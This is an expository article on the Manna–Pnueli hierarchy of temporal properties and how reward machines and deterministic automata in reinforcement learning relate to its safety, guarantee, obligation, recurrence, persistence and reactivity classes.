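# The Manna–Pnueli hierarchy of temporal properties and the limits of reward machines

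## What are temporal properties and reward machines?

A temporal property is a condition on how a system behaves over time, such as "the robot never enters a hazard" or "the robot keeps coming back to its depot". Computer scientists first studied such conditions to verify programs. In 1987 Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli arranged them in a hierarchy, which runs from properties that can be decided after a known number of steps to properties that no finite stretch of behaviour can settle. A reward machine is a small finite automaton that tracks what has happened so far and emits a reward at every step. Reward machines came later, from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can.

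Temporal properties and reward machines are connected because people who train agents often know what behaviour they want but not which rewards will produce it. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse robot that moves boxes. Its designer has to decide when to give a reward, how large the penalty for a collision should be relative to the reward for a delivery, and how much feedback to give along the way. The task can be written in one line of logic: eventually reach the target, and always avoid obstacles. But a learning algorithm needs numbers, so that line has to be converted into rewards. How well a finite machine can do this depends heavily on the property's place in the hierarchy.

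### Environments, words and policies

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, an initial state, and, for each state s and action a, the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to each state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know the probabilities and can only sample from them by acting. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it maps the history so far to a probability distribution over actions, but a memoryless policy depends only on the current state.

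Suppose a delivery robot moves around a building, with one state for each room. The label d holds at the depot, and h holds in a hazard, such as a wet stairwell. A labelling function L maps each state to the set of labels that hold there, so the depot gets {d} and an ordinary corridor gets the empty set ∅. As the robot moves, it produces an infinite sequence of label sets, called a word. If it starts at the depot, crosses two corridors, goes through the stairwell and returns to the depot, the word begins {d}, ∅, ∅, {h}, {d}. Any finite beginning of a word is called a prefix. A property is a set of words, the ones that count as correct. Because properties refer to labels and not to particular rooms, "never be where h holds" makes sense in every building that has a labelling function.

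There are two ways to score a policy. If the robot receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its discounted return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies strictly between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of its face value. The policy's value is the expected return over all the runs it might produce. If the goal is a property, the score is the satisfaction probability, the probability that a run under the policy has the property. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write this too as an expectation, of a function that equals 1 on the words with the property and 0 on all others.

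The two scores can rank policies differently. Jothimurugan and colleagues give a four-state MDP with a goal state that the agent never leaves. One action reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.5 and otherwise traps the agent in another state forever. The other leads to a waiting state, from which each further step reaches the goal with a small probability ε. The first policy satisfies "eventually reach the goal" with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 1, so the second is better by that score. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step spent in the goal, the expected returns are γ/(2(1 − γ)) for the first policy and εγ²/((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)) for the second. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, these are 4.5 and roughly 0.74, so the first policy has the higher return.

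### Linear temporal logic

Researchers usually write temporal properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. A formula combines labels with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and four temporal operators. It is true or false at each position of a word, and a word satisfies the formula if the formula is true at the first position.

| Formula | Reading | For the robot |
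|---|---|---|
| X φ | φ holds at the next step | X d: one step from now the robot is at the depot |
| F φ | φ holds now or at some later step | F d: the robot reaches the depot at least once |
| G φ | φ holds now and at every later step | G ¬h: the robot never enters a hazard |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that | ¬h U d: the robot reaches the depot and meets no hazard on the way |

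U and X would be enough on their own, since F φ abbreviates "true U φ" and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ.

Temporal operators can be nested. GF d means that at every step a visit to the depot still lies ahead, so the robot visits infinitely often. FG ¬h means that from some step onwards the robot stays out of hazards for good, however many it entered before. The order of the operators matters, because a word in which d holds only at every tenth step satisfies GF d but violates FG d. Yang and colleagues show that some standard control problems fit this notation naturally. Balancing a pole on a cart is G *up*, driving an underpowered car to a hilltop is F *goal*, and swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there is FG *up*.

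These formulas differ in whether and when a finite prefix of a run can settle them. A single visit to the depot makes F d true whatever happens next, and a single hazard makes G ¬h false. No prefix settles GF d, because the robot can always start or stop visiting the depot later. Manna and Pnueli's classes organise properties by such differences.

### Why a reward needs memory

In the textbook setting, the reward is a function r(s, a, s′) of one transition. Suppose a robot must collect coffee and then go to the office. Walking from the corridor into the office should earn a reward only if the robot has already been to the coffee machine. The transition is the same either way, so a function of the transition alone can't distinguish the two cases. One could extend the state by hand to record whether the robot is carrying coffee, but then every new task means rebuilding the model of the environment.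 Some recent work, such as *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), instead lets the reward depend on the entire history of states and actions. This is fully general, but there are infinitely many histories, so a learner needs a finite description of the reward function.

For some tasks, no memoryless reward can make only the successful policies optimal. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) show this with a two-state example in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*. A car can idle where it is or drive to a petrol station, from which it returns, and its task is to visit the station exactly once. They score policies by the long-run average reward per step. A successful run consists of idling apart from a few steps, so its average equals the reward for one step of idling. A car that idles for ever earns the same average without visiting the station, so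 any reward that makes the successful policies optimal also makes this failing policy optimal.

Discounting does not fix the problem with the memoryless reward in this example. With a discounted memoryless reward, a finite MDP always has an optimal policy that takes the same action every time it is in the same state. Here, such a policy either always idles, so the car makes no visits, or always drives off, so the car makes infinitely many.

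### The reward machine

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the reward machine to supply the missing memory. In its plainest form it is what automata theory calls a Mealy machine, a finite automaton with an output on every transition. Write 2^𝒫 for the collection of all sets of labels from a finite stock 𝒫. A reward machine then consists of

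- a finite set U of machine states,
- an initial state u₀ in U,
- a transition function δᵤ, which takes a machine state and a label set and returns the next machine state,
- a reward function δᵣ, which takes a machine state and a label set and returns a real number.

When the machine is in state u and the environment produces the label set σ, the machine moves to δᵤ(u, σ) and emits δᵣ(u, σ). *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) uses the same four parts.

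For the coffee task, give the robot's building two extra labels, c at the coffee machine and o at the office. Three machine states are enough. In u₀ the robot has no coffee yet, and a label set containing c moves the machine to u₁. In u₁ it has coffee, and a label set containing o moves the machine to u₂ with a reward of 1. In u₂ the job is done and nothing changes any more. Every other transition stays in place and emits 0. Suppose the robot wanders into the office first, goes back for coffee, delivers it, and then lingers in the office for a step:

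| Step | State before | Labels | State after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | u₀ | {o} | u₀ | 0 |
| 1 | u₀ | ∅ | u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | u₀ | {c} | u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | u₁ | ∅ | u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | u₁ | {o} | u₂ | 1 |
| 5 | u₂ | {o} | u₂ | 0 |

The label set {o} appears three times, with rewards of 0, 1 and 0, in that order. The rewards add up to 1, and with γ = 0.9 the discounted return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

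The original version of this task had fragile decorations in the building, and the machine had a fourth state for a robot that had broken one. The definition of a reward machine has changed slightly since then. In 2018, a machine emitted a whole reward function at each step, which was applied to the current transition, and a machine that emitted plain numbers was called a "simple" reward machine. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), a longer paper published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2022, added terminal states that end the episode and let labels depend on the action as well as the state. These changes matter less than what the machine reads as input. Le and colleagues let it read the environment's own states and actions, which ties it to one environment. A machine that reads only labels works in any environment where those labels apply,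 and *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind "abstract".

According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, a reward machine can express a history-dependent reward as long as finitely many regular expressions can distinguish the histories that the reward treats differently. The machine's memory is finite, so it cannot count without a bound. For example, it can give the robot a reward of 1 for each visit to the depot, but not a reward of n for the nth visit, because it would need a new state for every n.

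### The product

A reward machine's rewards depend on history if the state includes only the environment's state, but not if it also includes the machine's. The states of the product MDP are therefore pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state. From (s, u), action a leads to (s′, u′) with the original probability P(s, a, s′) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)), and with probability 0 otherwise. The reward for that step is δᵣ(u, L(s′)).

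In the coffee task, entering the office from (corridor, u₀) leads to (office, u₀) and earns 0, while entering it from (corridor, u₁) leads to (office, u₂) and earns 1. These are now different transitions, so an ordinary reward function can assign them different rewards. However, pairing the states makes the state space larger. A building with 100 rooms and a machine with three states give 300 pairs.

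Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a policy has the same expected return in the product as in the environment with the machine attached. Standard algorithms therefore work without changes, and one that converges to an optimal policy on any finite MDP will also do so on the product. The agent can run the product without knowing the transition probabilities. After each step, it reads the labels of the new state and updates u. A policy that depends only on the current pair (s, u) is equivalent to a finite-memory policy in the building. This is useful because, as Yang and colleagues note, the best policy for an LTL formula generally needs memory.

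The construction relies on δᵤ being a function. Each run of the robot then corresponds to exactly one run of the product, and the machine adds a record of the past without adding any choices. Some automata for temporal properties allow several next states for the same input, and constructing the product takes more care for those.

### Two senses of realising a property

What it means for a reward machine to "express" or "capture" a temporal property varies between papers, and the difficulty depends on which meaning is used.

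The stricter sense is word-level realisation, which requires the machine's undiscounted total reward to be 1 on every word that satisfies the property and 0 on every other word, up to an added constant. The coffee machine does this for "coffee, then office". For G ¬h, two states are enough. The machine emits −1 at the first hazard and 0 at every other step, so the total is 0 on safe words and −1 on the rest, and adding 1 gives the required values. This sense treats a reward machine as a function from infinite words to numbers. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) does the same, but its function is a discounted sum.

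Policy-level realisation is a weaker requirement. Every policy that is optimal for the machine's rewards must also maximise the satisfaction probability, but the totals on individual words can take any values. Alur and colleagues formalise this as an "optimality preserving specification translation". They require it to hold for all transition probabilities, because the agent does not know them and the machine's designer cannot tailor the machine to them.

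Word-level realisation implies policy-level realisation. If the total reward is 1 + c on each word that satisfies the property and c on every other word, then a policy's expected total is its satisfaction probability plus c. Expected reward therefore ranks all policies by satisfaction probability, and a policy whose expected reward is within 0.01 of the best also has a satisfaction probability within 0.01 of the best. Policy-level realisation alone guarantees nothing about near-optimal policies.

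The converse fails. For GF d, suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 for each visit to the depot, with γ = 0.9. Its totals do not separate good words from bad ones, since a word with a hundred early visits and none afterwards can have a higher total than one with infinitely many rare visits. Yet in a building where every room has a route to the depot, an optimal robot visits the depot infinitely often with probability 1, because a robot that stopped visiting would miss reward it could still collect.

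The same machine can fail in another building. Suppose the robot must choose between two wings with no way back. In the first, it can spend fifty steps in a row at a depot, which then closes permanently. In the second, it can visit a depot every ten steps forever. The discounted returns are about 9.9 and 1.5, so the optimal robot picks the first wing and violates GF d with certainty. A claim that a machine realises a property at the policy level therefore has to state the range of environments it covers.

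Statements in the literature that look contradictory often differ in these respects. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) states that reward machines are equivalent to regular expressions and cannot express specifications over an infinite sequence. Le and colleagues prove that every LTL property has an optimality-preserving translation into a reward machine. The first statement is roughly right about the word level, but too strong even there, because G ¬h constrains an infinite word and a two-state machine realises it. Le and colleagues' theorem concerns the policy level. It also uses average reward instead of a sum, and the machine is built for a given set of states and actions and can read them. Alur and colleagues prove that, under average reward, no single machine that reads only labels works for GF d in every environment.

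## What are the classes in Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy?

A property is a set of infinite words, but an observer of a running system only ever sees a finite prefix. In *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, Manna and Pnueli (1990) therefore start from finite words, which are easier to handle, and build sets of infinite words from sets of finite ones. They use four operators, each of which defines a class of properties, and get two more classes by combining these classes.

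Manna and Pnueli had a practical reason for classifying properties. A specification is usually a list of requirements, and it is easy to leave one out. In their example, two processes share a resource that only one may use at a time. An obvious requirement is that the two never use it together, but a system in which neither process ever gets access meets that requirement. The list also needs a requirement of another kind, that a process that requests access eventually gets it. A designer can go through the classes and check whether the list is missing a requirement from any of them.

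The classes are older than the paper. Landweber described the lower ones in 1969 for automata on infinite words, and Wagner analysed the complete hierarchy in 1979. Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck brought the classification into temporal logic in 1985. Manna and Pnueli presented their main results in 1987, but that year's proceedings contain only an abstract, so the 1990 paper is the usual reference. They apologize in it for having renamed the classes so often.

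### The operators A, E, R and P

Write Σ for the set of letters that words are made of. For the delivery robot, a letter is a label set such as {d} or ∅. Let Φ be any set of non-empty finite words, and call a prefix good if it belongs to Φ. Then

- A(Φ) is the set of words whose prefixes are all good,
- E(Φ) is the set of words with at least one good prefix,
- R(Φ) is the set of words with infinitely many good prefixes,
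- P(Φ) is the set of words with all but finitely many prefixes good.

Manna and Pnueli illustrate the operators with regular expressions over letters such as a and b. Here a⁺ means one or more a's, b* means zero or more b's, Σ* means any finite sequence of letters, and a superscript ω means endless repetition.

Take Φ = a⁺b*, the finite words made of one or more a's followed by zero or more b's. A(Φ) contains a^ω and every word that has a finite block of a's followed by b's forever. Any other infinite word has a prefix outside Φ, such as b or aba. E(Φ) is much larger and contains every infinite word that begins with a, because the one-letter prefix a is in Φ.

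For R and P, take Φ = Σ*b, the finite words that end in b. R(Φ) is (Σ*b)^ω, the words with infinitely many b's. P(Φ) is Σ*b^ω, the words that contain only b's from some point on. The word ababab… belongs to R(Φ) but not to P(Φ), since every second prefix ends in a.

In the robot example, if Φ is the set of finite sequences that end at the depot, then A(Φ) is G d, E(Φ) is F d, R(Φ) is GF d and P(Φ) is FG d.

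Some recent work writes the operators as quantifiers over prefixes: ∀ for A, ∃ for E, ∀∃ for R and ∃∀ for P. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) builds a logic on them. A basic formula of LTLf+ is one quantifier in front of a formula of LTLf, the version of LTL for finite sequences. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example ∀∃ F(a ∧ X false). Under that paper's semantics for LTLf, "X false" is true only at the last position of a sequence, so the formula requires infinitely many prefixes whose last position satisfies a, which is GF a in ordinary LTL.

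### The six classes and the one beneath them

The operators give four basic classes, and Boolean combinations (with "and", "or" and "not") give two compound ones.

- A safety property is A(Φ) for some Φ.
- A guarantee property is E(Φ) for some Φ.
- An obligation property is a Boolean combination of safety and guarantee properties.
- A recurrence property is R(Φ) for some Φ.
- A persistence property is P(Φ) for some Φ.
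- A reactivity property is a Boolean combination of recurrence and persistence properties.

These definitions require the property to equal A(Φ), E(Φ), R(Φ) or P(Φ), not just to be a subset of it. Černá and Pelánek (2003), in *Relating Hierarchy of Linear Temporal Properties to Model Checking*, define safety by requiring only that every word with the property has all its prefixes in Φ. Read literally, that makes every property a safety property, because Φ could contain all finite words. The definition by Esparza, Rubio and Sickert (2023), in *A Simple Rewrite System for the Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic*, has the necessary "if and only if".

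The name "obligation" comes from conditional requirements, such as "if the robot ever picks up a parcel, it must at some time visit the depot." A word satisfies this requirement if it contains no pick-up, which is a safety property, or if it contains a visit to the depot, which is a guarantee property. By contrast, F d requires the visit whether or not the robot picks up a parcel.

The properties that are both safety and guarantee form a smaller class beneath the six. Manna and Pnueli did not name this class, and its members are called fixed-horizon properties here. In Yang and colleagues' definition, each such property has a number H, the horizon, such that any two words that agree on their first H letters either both have the property or both lack it.

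For a finite set of letters, the two descriptions agree. A property with a horizon is both safety and guarantee. Conversely, if a property is both, every word has a prefix that settles whether the word has the property. Suppose there were no common bound on the length of these prefixes. Then there would be unsettled prefixes of every length, and since each prefix has only finitely many one-letter extensions, they would form an infinite tree with finite branching. By König's lemma, this tree has an infinite path. That path would be a word that no prefix settles, which is a contradiction.

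*Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025) notes that this class corresponds to the formulas with X as their only temporal operator. Yang and colleagues call the class "finitary", but Manna and Pnueli use that term for an arbitrary set of finite words.

### Negation, combination and inclusion

Negation exchanges safety with guarantee and recurrence with persistence. A word is outside A(Φ) exactly when it has a prefix outside Φ, so the complement of A(Φ) is E(Φᶜ), where Φᶜ contains the finite words that are not in Φ. A word is outside R(Φ) exactly when all but finitely many of its prefixes are in Φᶜ, so the complement of R(Φ) is P(Φᶜ). For example, the negation of G ¬h is F h, and the negation of GF d is FG ¬d. Obligation and reactivity are closed under negation.

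Each basic class is closed under "and" and "or". Most cases are easy to show, but the conjunction of two recurrence properties is harder. Suppose the robot must visit both the depot and the coffee machine infinitely often. No prefix ends at both places, so Manna and Pnueli count each prefix that ends at the coffee machine if the robot has been at the depot since its previous visit there. There are infinitely many such prefixes exactly when the robot visits both places infinitely often.

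Every safety or guarantee property is also both a recurrence property and a persistence property. For instance, G ¬h holds exactly when infinitely many prefixes are free of hazards, because infinitely many such prefixes cover the whole word. F d holds exactly when infinitely many prefixes contain a depot visit, because every prefix after the first visit contains it. Both arguments also work with "all but finitely many" in place of "infinitely many", which gives persistence. Recurrence and persistence are each closed under "and" and "or", so they also contain every obligation property.

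These inclusions are strict, as GF d shows. Suppose GF d were a persistence property P(Φ) for some Φ. Start with any finite sequence and let the robot stay away from the depot. If it stayed away for ever, the word would violate GF d, so some later prefix must lie outside Φ. At that point, send the robot to the depot, then let it stay away again until another prefix lies outside Φ, and so on. The resulting word has infinitely many depot visits and infinitely many prefixes outside Φ, so it satisfies GF d but is not in P(Φ). Hence GF d is not a persistence property, and so not an obligation property either. By negation, FG d is not a recurrence property.

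Manna and Pnueli state without proof that the properties that are both recurrence and persistence properties are exactly the obligation properties. This holds for every property that a finite automaton can recognise, and so for everything in LTL, but not for arbitrary sets of words. For a counterexample over the letters a and b, let n be the number of a's before the first b, and count the b's after that first one, stopping at n. A word has the property if it contains a b and the final count is even. The count changes at most n times and then stays fixed, so infinitely many prefixes have an even count exactly when all but finitely many do. The property is therefore both a recurrence and a persistence property. But a Boolean combination of k guarantee properties can change its provisional truth value at most k times along a word, because each of the k can go from unfulfilled to fulfilled only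 once. Since n has no upper limit, no finite combination can express this property.

Vishnikin (2026) proves in *On omega-powers of infinite difference rank* that such exceptions occur even among omega-powers, each of which consists of all infinite concatenations of words from a single set of finite words. In these cases, that set of finite words cannot be regular.

### Classifying the robot's tasks

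| Formula | Lowest class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ¬h ∧ X ¬h | Fixed-horizon | The first two letters decide it |
| G ¬h | Safety | Every prefix must be free of hazards |
| F d | Guarantee | One prefix must end at the depot |
| F d ∧ G ¬h | Obligation | It combines a guarantee and a safety property |
| GF d | Recurrence | Infinitely many prefixes must end at the depot |
| FG d | Persistence | All but finitely many prefixes must end at the depot |
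| GF d ∧ FG ¬h | Reactivity | It combines a recurrence and a persistence property |

Fixing one of the labels shows that neither conjunction belongs to a lower class. On words without hazards, F d ∧ G ¬h reduces to F d, which is not a safety property. On words where d holds at every step, it reduces to G ¬h, which is not a guarantee property. Under the same two restrictions, GF d ∧ FG ¬h reduces to GF d, which is not a persistence property, and to FG ¬h, which is not a recurrence property.

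The common requirement G(request → F answer), which means that every request is eventually answered, is harder to classify at a glance. It is a recurrence property. To see this, call a prefix good if no request is pending at its end, where one answer clears all the requests made up to that step. If every request is answered, there are infinitely many good prefixes, because at any point either nothing is pending or the next answer clears every pending request. If some request is never answered, every prefix from that request onwards is bad. The property therefore equals R(Φ), where Φ is the set of good prefixes. It is not a safety property, even though it begins with G, because no finite delay proves that an answer will never come. It is not an obligation property either, because it reduces to GF answer on words with a request at every step.

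Requests and answers also show how small changes of wording move a requirement through the hierarchy. Manna and Pnueli list five versions.

| Requirement | Formula | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A request at the very first step gets an answer | request → F answer | Guarantee |
| If there is ever a request, an answer follows the earliest one | F request → F(answer ∧ a request has occurred) | Obligation |
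| Every request gets an answer | G(request → F answer) | Recurrence |
| After any request, the answer eventually holds for good | G(request → FG answer) | Persistence |
| Infinitely many requests get infinitely many answers | GF request → GF answer | Reactivity |

The reactivity version still holds if a system ignores any finite number of requests. Manna and Pnueli warn against reading it too literally, because no implementation can wait to find out whether infinitely many requests will arrive. A sensible system therefore tries to answer every request. They use the same pattern for "strong fairness" in concurrent programs, where a step that is possible infinitely often must be taken infinitely often.

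Obligation and reactivity each contain an infinite sequence of nested subclasses. Every reactivity property is a conjunction of finitely many conditions, each of which is a disjunction of a recurrence property and a persistence property. For every k, some reactivity properties need k + 1 such conditions. The property GF request → GF answer needs only one, since it is equivalent to GF answer ∨ FG ¬request, while GF d ∧ FG ¬h needs two.

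### Normal forms in temporal logic

The operators of LTL in the previous section look only forwards. Manna and Pnueli add operators that look back, such as "previous" (φ held one step ago), "once" (φ holds now or held at some earlier step) and "since". If a formula contains no forward-looking operators, its truth at a position depends only on the word up to that position. Such a past formula therefore picks out a set of finite words and can take the role of Φ. This gives each class a normal form, in which p and q stand for past formulas:

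| Class | Normal form | Forward-looking fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-horizon | X as the only temporal operator | Δ₀ |
| Safety | G p | Π₁ |
| Guarantee | F p | Σ₁ |
| Obligation | Conjunction of formulas G p ∨ F q | Δ₁ |
| Recurrence | GF p | Π₂ |
| Persistence | FG p | Σ₂ |
| Reactivity | Conjunction of formulas GF p ∨ FG q | Δ₂ |

If a property belongs to a class and LTL can express it, then some formula in that class's normal form expresses it. For example, ¬h U d becomes F(d ∧ "no hazard at any earlier step"), which has the form F p.

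The last column refers to a version without past operators, which Chang, Manna and Pnueli published in 1992. (Σ here names a class of formulas, not the set of letters.) They first rewrite each formula so that negations stand only in front of labels. F and U then require something to happen within finite time, while G and W ("weak until") hold unless something goes wrong. The formula φ W ψ is like φ U ψ, except that ψ need never happen if φ holds for ever. Besides X, "and" and "or", a guarantee formula uses only F and U, and a safety formula uses only G and W. Recurrence formulas may have F and U nested inside G and W, and persistence formulas may have G and W nested inside F and U. The simplest examples are GF d and FG d, respectively.

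By the normalisation theorem, every LTL formula is equivalent to a reactivity formula, so the deeper nesting that LTL allows, such as F over G over F, adds no classes above reactivity.

The 1985 proof turns a formula into an automaton, the automaton into a regular expression, and the regular expression back into a formula. The resulting formula can be larger than any fixed tower of exponentials in the length of the original. Sickert and Esparza (2020), in *An Efficient Normalisation Procedure for Linear Temporal Logic*, replaced this procedure with a few rewriting rules that increase the formula's length at most exponentially. They verified their proof in Isabelle, a proof assistant.

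Their method splits words by what happens infinitely often. One of their examples is F(a ∧ G(b ∨ F c)): at some step a holds, and at every step from then on either b holds or c holds then or later. If c holds infinitely often, the inner condition G(b ∨ F c) is automatically true, and only F a remains to be checked. If c holds only finitely often, then b must hold for ever after the last c. The formula is therefore equivalent to

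(F a ∧ GF c) ∨ F(a ∧ ((b ∨ F c) U G b)).

Neither half contains more than one change between the two groups of operators. A longer formula has more subformulas that may or may not hold infinitely often. The procedure takes the disjunction over all combinations of these possibilities, which causes the exponential growth.

The 2020 procedure goes through every combination even when only a small part of the formula is not in normal form. For one family of formulas, it produces 2ⁿ⁺¹ disjuncts, although an equivalent normal form of length proportional to n exists. Esparza and colleagues later introduced rules that rewrite only the parts that are not in normal form. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best-performing programs for constructing controllers from LTL formulas now start from this normal form.

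The hierarchy also extends beyond LTL to all ω-regular properties (those that finite automata on infinite words can recognise), and the reactivity class contains all of them. "The robot is at the depot at every even-numbered step, wherever it is in between" is a safety property that no LTL formula can express, because LTL cannot count modulo two.

### The topological view

Manna and Pnueli also describe the classes in terms of distance. If two words first differ at position j, counting from 0, the distance between them is 2⁻ʲ, so words that share a long prefix are close together. A sequence of words converges to a limit if its members agree with the limit on longer and longer prefixes. For example, the words b^ω, ab^ω, aab^ω, aaab^ω and so on converge to a^ω.

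A set is closed if it contains the limits of all its convergent sequences. The safety properties are exactly the closed sets. F d is not closed. For example, the robot might first reach the depot at step 10 in one word, at step 100 in the next, at step 1,000 in the next and so on, and otherwise wander through unlabelled corridors. All of these words satisfy F d, but they converge to a word in which the robot never reaches the depot. G ¬h is closed, because a hazard in the limit would also appear in every word that agrees with the limit for long enough.

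A set of words is open if each word in it has some prefix such that every word with that prefix is also in the set. For example, if the robot reaches the depot at step 7, every word that matches this one through step 7 also satisfies F d. The guarantee properties are exactly the open sets, and the fixed-horizon properties are both open and closed.

The next level comes from infinite combinations of open or closed sets. The recurrence properties are exactly the G-delta sets, which are intersections of countably many open sets. For example, GF d is the intersection, over all k, of the open sets "at least k visits to the depot". The persistence properties are exactly the F-sigma sets, which are unions of countably many closed sets. For example, FG ¬h is the union, over all k, of the closed sets "no hazard from step k onwards".

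The compound classes are obligation, which consists of the finite Boolean combinations of open sets, and reactivity, which consists of the finite Boolean combinations of G-delta sets. The counting example above does not meet the restriction to finite combinations. By the Hausdorff–Kuratowski theorem, which *Finite-memory strategies in two-player infinite games* (2021) uses, every set that is both G-delta and F-sigma can be built from open sets by repeated differences, but this may take infinitely many stages. For ω-regular sets, finitely many stages are enough. Landweber also showed that it is decidable whether a given ω-regular set is open, closed, G-delta or F-sigma, as *An Effective Property of ω-Rational Functions* (2018) recounts.

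### Safety and liveness

A better-known classification, which Leslie Lamport proposed informally in 1977, has only two classes. A safety property holds if something bad never happens, and a liveness property holds if something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider formally defined liveness in 1985. A property is a liveness property if every finite sequence can be extended to a word that has the property, so it is never too late to satisfy the property.

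Both classifications define safety in the same way, but they divide the rest differently. The formulas F d, GF d, FG d and GF d ∧ FG ¬h are all liveness properties, because a robot can satisfy each of them after any finite history, but they belong to four different classes in the hierarchy. The formula ¬h U d is a guarantee property but not a liveness property, because a hazard before the robot reaches the depot makes it impossible to satisfy.

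Many useful properties are neither safety nor liveness properties, but every property is the intersection of one of each. For ¬h U d, the safety part is ¬h W d, which requires that no hazard occur before the first depot visit, or ever if the depot is never visited. The liveness part is F d. For any property, one can take the safety part to be the set of words whose every prefix can be extended to a word with the property. The liveness part then contains the words with the property and the words with a prefix that cannot be extended in this way.

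Manna and Pnueli show that if the original property belongs to one of the five classes other than safety, its liveness part can be chosen from the same class. They therefore describe the two classifications as in some sense orthogonal. Knowing that a requirement is a liveness property does not tell us whether a single good event is enough, as in F d, or good events must continue for ever, as in GF d.

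### When a formula hides its class

The classes sort properties, not formulas, and different formulas can express the same property. Černá and Pelánek give the example G p ∨ (p U q). With p as "no hazard" and q as "depot", it becomes G ¬h ∨ (¬h U d). This is a safety property, although the formula looks like an obligation because it joins a safety formula to a guarantee formula. A word violates the property only if a hazard occurs before the robot reaches the depot, and the prefix up to that hazard already proves the violation. A shorter formula for the same property is ¬h W d.

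Assumptions about the environment can mislead in the same way. De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate obligation formulas with the pattern "if the word always stays within the domain, then it eventually reaches each goal". For the robot, this might be G *unlocked* → F d, meaning that if the doors always stay unlocked, the robot eventually reaches the depot. The formula contains a safety part and a guarantee part, but the implication negates the safety part, so the whole formula is equivalent to F(¬*unlocked* ∨ d), which is only a guarantee property.

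A reliable classification therefore has to examine the property itself. *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, from the documentation for Spot, a software library for automata on infinite words, describes a command that does this for any LTL formula, translating it into an automaton if necessary. The command always finds the lowest class, but Spot cannot always produce an equivalent formula whose syntax shows that class.

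## Which automata recognise each class, and when must they guess?

A reward machine is deterministic, because its current state and the next label set determine the next state. So it helps to know, before turning a temporal property into rewards, whether a deterministic finite automaton can recognise the property. Such an automaton exists for every ω-regular property in every class of the hierarchy. The classes differ in the acceptance condition they need, the rule that decides which infinite runs are accepting. If the condition is too weak for the class, the automaton has to guess.

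An automaton on infinite words has a finite set Q of states, an initial state, and a transition function δ that lists the possible next states for each state and letter. It is deterministic if the list never has more than one entry. A run on a word is an infinite sequence of states that begins in the initial state and follows δ as the automaton reads the word. Since a run has no last state, most acceptance conditions depend on Inf(r), the set of states that the run r visits infinitely often. A nondeterministic automaton can have many runs on the same word, and it accepts the word if at least one of them is accepting.

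### The automata from safety to reactivity

The four basic classes are each defined from a set Φ of good prefixes. If Φ is regular, a finite automaton can end in a final state exactly when the prefix it has read is good. In *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives*, De Giacomo, Li and colleagues (2025) convert this automaton into one for infinite words, changing it differently for each class.

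For a safety property every prefix must be good, so one can delete all transitions into non-final states and accept every run that never gets stuck. Spot's *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli* calls such an automaton a monitor. The monitor for G ¬h has a single state with a self-loop on every letter without h, so a run gets stuck at the first hazard.

One good prefix is enough to satisfy a guarantee property, so the final states become sinks, which no run leaves. The automaton for F d stays in one state until it reads a letter that contains d, then moves to an accepting sink.

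Obligation properties need a more general condition. A Büchi automaton marks some states as accepting, and it accepts a run r if Inf(r) contains at least one of them. Two states belong to the same strongly connected component if each can reach the other. A Büchi automaton is weak if no component contains both accepting and non-accepting states. Deterministic weak Büchi automata recognise exactly the obligation properties.

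For F d ∧ G ¬h, three states are enough: *before* (no depot visit and no hazard so far), *after* (a depot visit and no hazard) and *failed* (a hazard). Only *after* is accepting. Each state is its own component, since a run can pass from *before* to *after* and from either to *failed*, but never back. In any weak automaton, a run changes component finitely often and is accepting if the component it ends up in is accepting. Manna and Pnueli express this restriction with ranks. Each state has a rank between 0 and k, which never falls along a transition and rises whenever a run passes from a bad state to a good one, so this happens at most k times. This bound also makes rewards easy to attach, as the next section explains.

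For a recurrence property, the finite automaton for Φ becomes a Büchi automaton when its final states are used as accepting states. A run visits these states infinitely often exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are in Φ. For GF d, two states record whether the last letter contained d. For G(request → F answer), two states record whether a request is pending. Both automata are deterministic but not weak, because a run can alternate between the accepting and the non-accepting state infinitely often. Conversely, every deterministic Büchi automaton recognises a recurrence property, because Φ can be the set of prefixes that lead to an accepting state.

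Co-Büchi automata recognise persistence properties using the dual condition. A co-Büchi automaton marks some states as rejecting and accepts a run r if Inf(r) contains none of them. The two-state automaton for GF d also recognises FG d if we keep its states and transitions and change only the acceptance condition, making "the last letter did not contain d" a rejecting state.

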